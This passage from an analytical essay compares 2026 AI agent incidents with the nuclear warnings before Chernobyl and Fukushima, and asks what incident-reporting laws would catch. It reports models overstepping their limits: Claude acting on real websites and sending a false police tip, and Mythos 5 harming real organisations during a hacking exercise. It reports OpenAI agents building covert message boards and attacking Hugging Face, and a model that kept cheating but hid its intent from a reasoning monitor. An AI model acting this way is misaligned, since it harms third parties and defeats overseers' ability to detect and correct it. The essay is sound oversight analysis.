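Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every agency involved. It did not name the agencies publicly, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses. One case became public anyway. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), a Claude model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

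*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) adds that Anthropic's disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic had already built a monitor, which it described at the end of August, that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

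Cutting off the web is a good interim measure, like resetting the upper stops on the RBMK's rods, because it works whatever the agent tries to do. But it applies to evaluations, and some of the October cases came from Anthropic's ordinary internal use of Claude. Web access is also the reason many customers want agents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the underlying causes as poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The information was public, so the closest nuclear parallel is the void coefficient, which Soviet engineers measured repeatedly without giving the results enough weight.

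An experiment suggests that better labelling of tests would not be enough. Researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that Claude was not in a simulation. Anthropic reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. The company also noted that in the original incidents each Claude had acted alone, stuck to its exercise and never tried to hide what it did.

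In a further case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer provides internet access by default in its hacking tests. A rate of about one in five is hard to dismiss as a one-off, though these runs combined an instruction to hack, internet access and disabled safeguards.

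### Who can speak, and to whom

Outside reviewers can only assess a warning if companies let them see it. On 20 October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

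An AI system that is safe only because its abilities are limited stops being safe once it outgrows those limits. Similarly, an inspector could have correctly judged an RBMK's void coefficient safe in the reactor's first months, but the same judgment would have been wrong a few years later.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR material that weakened its case. TEPCO, by contrast, did not show NISA its estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami until four days before the disaster.

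OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, eleven days before METR's review appeared. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

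The public evidence does not show who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control details of its security, especially when outsiders could exploit unrepaired weaknesses. But whoever is right, cautious employees will talk to evaluators less if they cannot tell which conversations are safe. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

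The nuclear record suggests that this kind of loss is easy to underrate. TEPCO's civil engineers kept their jobs and could speak freely to their managers about tsunami risk, but they had no regular way to take their concerns beyond those managers. A channel to an outside evaluator is valuable because it does not depend on one manager's judgment. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the root causes of the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. METR's own work on Hugging Face had excluded the question of root causes.

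### What reporting laws would have caught

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report them within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The New York law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

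The event that starts a reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and told the public a day later, faster than either law would require. If the clock had started with the alert of 27 June, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 30 June, eight days before the agents regained internet access, and a 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, the second day of the attack.

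But on-call staff had decided on 27 June that the test could continue, so probably nobody would have reported the alert as a critical incident. California's definition is also narrow, covering deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in injured nobody, and only the deception clause could easily apply. A company might argue that its agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than their developer.

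A deadline does not help if a company does not know that an incident has happened. Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for about seven months, and the deadline under California's law starts only when the company discovers the incident.

Setting these duties beside the nuclear warnings shows which failures they could repair.

| Nuclear warning | What failed | Would a duty to report incidents have helped? |
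|---|---|---|
| Leningrad, 1975 | The ministry kept the causes from the staff at Chernobyl | Yes, if the report had reached other plants as well as the state |
| Ignalina, 1983 | Managers received a notice that gave little reason for alarm | Hardly, because a measurement that harms nobody is not an incident |
| Blayais, 1999 | TEPCO studied the flood and found a reason to do nothing | No, because TEPCO already had the information |
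| TEPCO's estimate, 2008 | The regulator did not see it for almost three years | Only if the duty also covered calculations |

The California law partly covers findings as well as incidents. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If Japan had imposed a similar duty in 2008, NISA might have seen the 15.7-metre estimate that year. But it might still have waited for more research, as it did when its own working group brought up the tsunami of 869.

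Sharing reports with other companies is a separate problem. The state is to publish summaries of incidents anonymously, which protects companies, but only once a year, which is slow. After Davis-Besse, 18 months passed without a clear instruction to other operators, and an annual summary could easily delay a warning by a year. In July 2026 Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had published an account, and this public disclosure worked faster than a confidential report to a state office would have.

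CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* covers a further proposal, SB 813, which was moving through California's legislature at about the time of METR's report. The bill concerns independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would check developers' safety work. Such bodies could address the Soviet problem of a regulator that belonged to the ministry it supervised. Their independence would still depend on who chose and paid them, and on whether they could publish their findings without the company's consent.

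### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

AI companies have disclosed far more than the Soviet nuclear ministries did. The Soviet Union admitted the control rod flaw abroad almost four years after engineers measured it at Ignalina, whereas OpenAI published a technical account of its incident within six weeks. That supports the people who expect correction, but OpenAI had little room to stay silent in July because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it. The agents' message boards from May had produced no public victim, and they came to light only in August, after the attack had prompted people to look.

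Software is also easier to change than a reactor. Stopping ExploitGym did not require manufacturing new control rods or building a seawall, and OpenAI rebuilt its compromised service in about a day. This removes one of the main excuses in the nuclear record, that repairs were expensive and slow. But the ease of changing software also makes a shallow repair more tempting. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa could not restart until TEPCO had dealt with the earthquake danger, which gave engineers time to examine the plant. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the service.

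Unlike reactors, AI agents can respond to their engineers' precautions. The model behind most of the July attack had trained during the weeks when other agents were using the first message board. After OpenAI's repair closed the old route, agents built a new board by a different method. Attempts to correct a model's behaviour can also remove the warning signs. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing down the intention. This has no parallel in the nuclear cases, where lowering the RBMK's void coefficient did not make it harder to measure.

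For this reason, a year with few observed incidents is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for reactors. If observed incidents become rarer after a company changes its training, its models may be behaving better or hiding more of their misbehavior. This difference also affects how the near-miss experiments apply to AI, because people already take comfort from lucky escapes they can see.

Experts also disagree more about the mechanism. Soviet engineers could measure how a control rod affected reactivity, but researchers have no comparable measurement of why an AI agent cheats. OpenAI's explanation combines impossible tasks, persistence and rewards for cheating, while Anthropic's emphasises motivated reasoning and narrow pursuit of a goal. These explanations could describe the same fault or different ones. A company that wants to delay an expensive remedy can ask for more research, as TEPCO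 did in response to the 2002 earthquake evaluation.

Seismologists cannot rerun an earthquake, but AI researchers can give the same model the same task hundreds of times and change one condition, as Anthropic did when it made its exercise look more real. A disagreement that might have occupied a tsunami committee for years could be settled in weeks. This works only if the people with doubts can run the model. OpenAI locked away the model that led the July attack, which was sensible for security, but the outside investigators could not query it.

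Speed is the largest difference. METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that this was doubling about every 3.6 months. The finding at Ignalina came about 29 months before Chernobyl. Over 29 months, time horizons would double about eight times:

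2^(29/3.6) ≈ 270

The best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's new tasks. If the trend held, they would reach about 7,200 hours, or more than three and a half years of full-time human work. The trend may not hold, and a long time horizon does not imply a dangerous intention. Still, an RBMK in 1986 had the same control rods that engineers had tested in 1983, while an AI company would replace a tested model several times in the same span of time. TEPCO planned to wait from July 2008 until October 2012 for a committee's opinion, and at the trend's pace the time horizon would double 14 times in a period that long.

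Warnings can come just as quickly. OpenAI's agents first wrote a file to the shared service on 20 April 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face began 82 days later, well within one doubling. An inspector who visited every three months could have come on 19 April and 19 July and missed everything in between.
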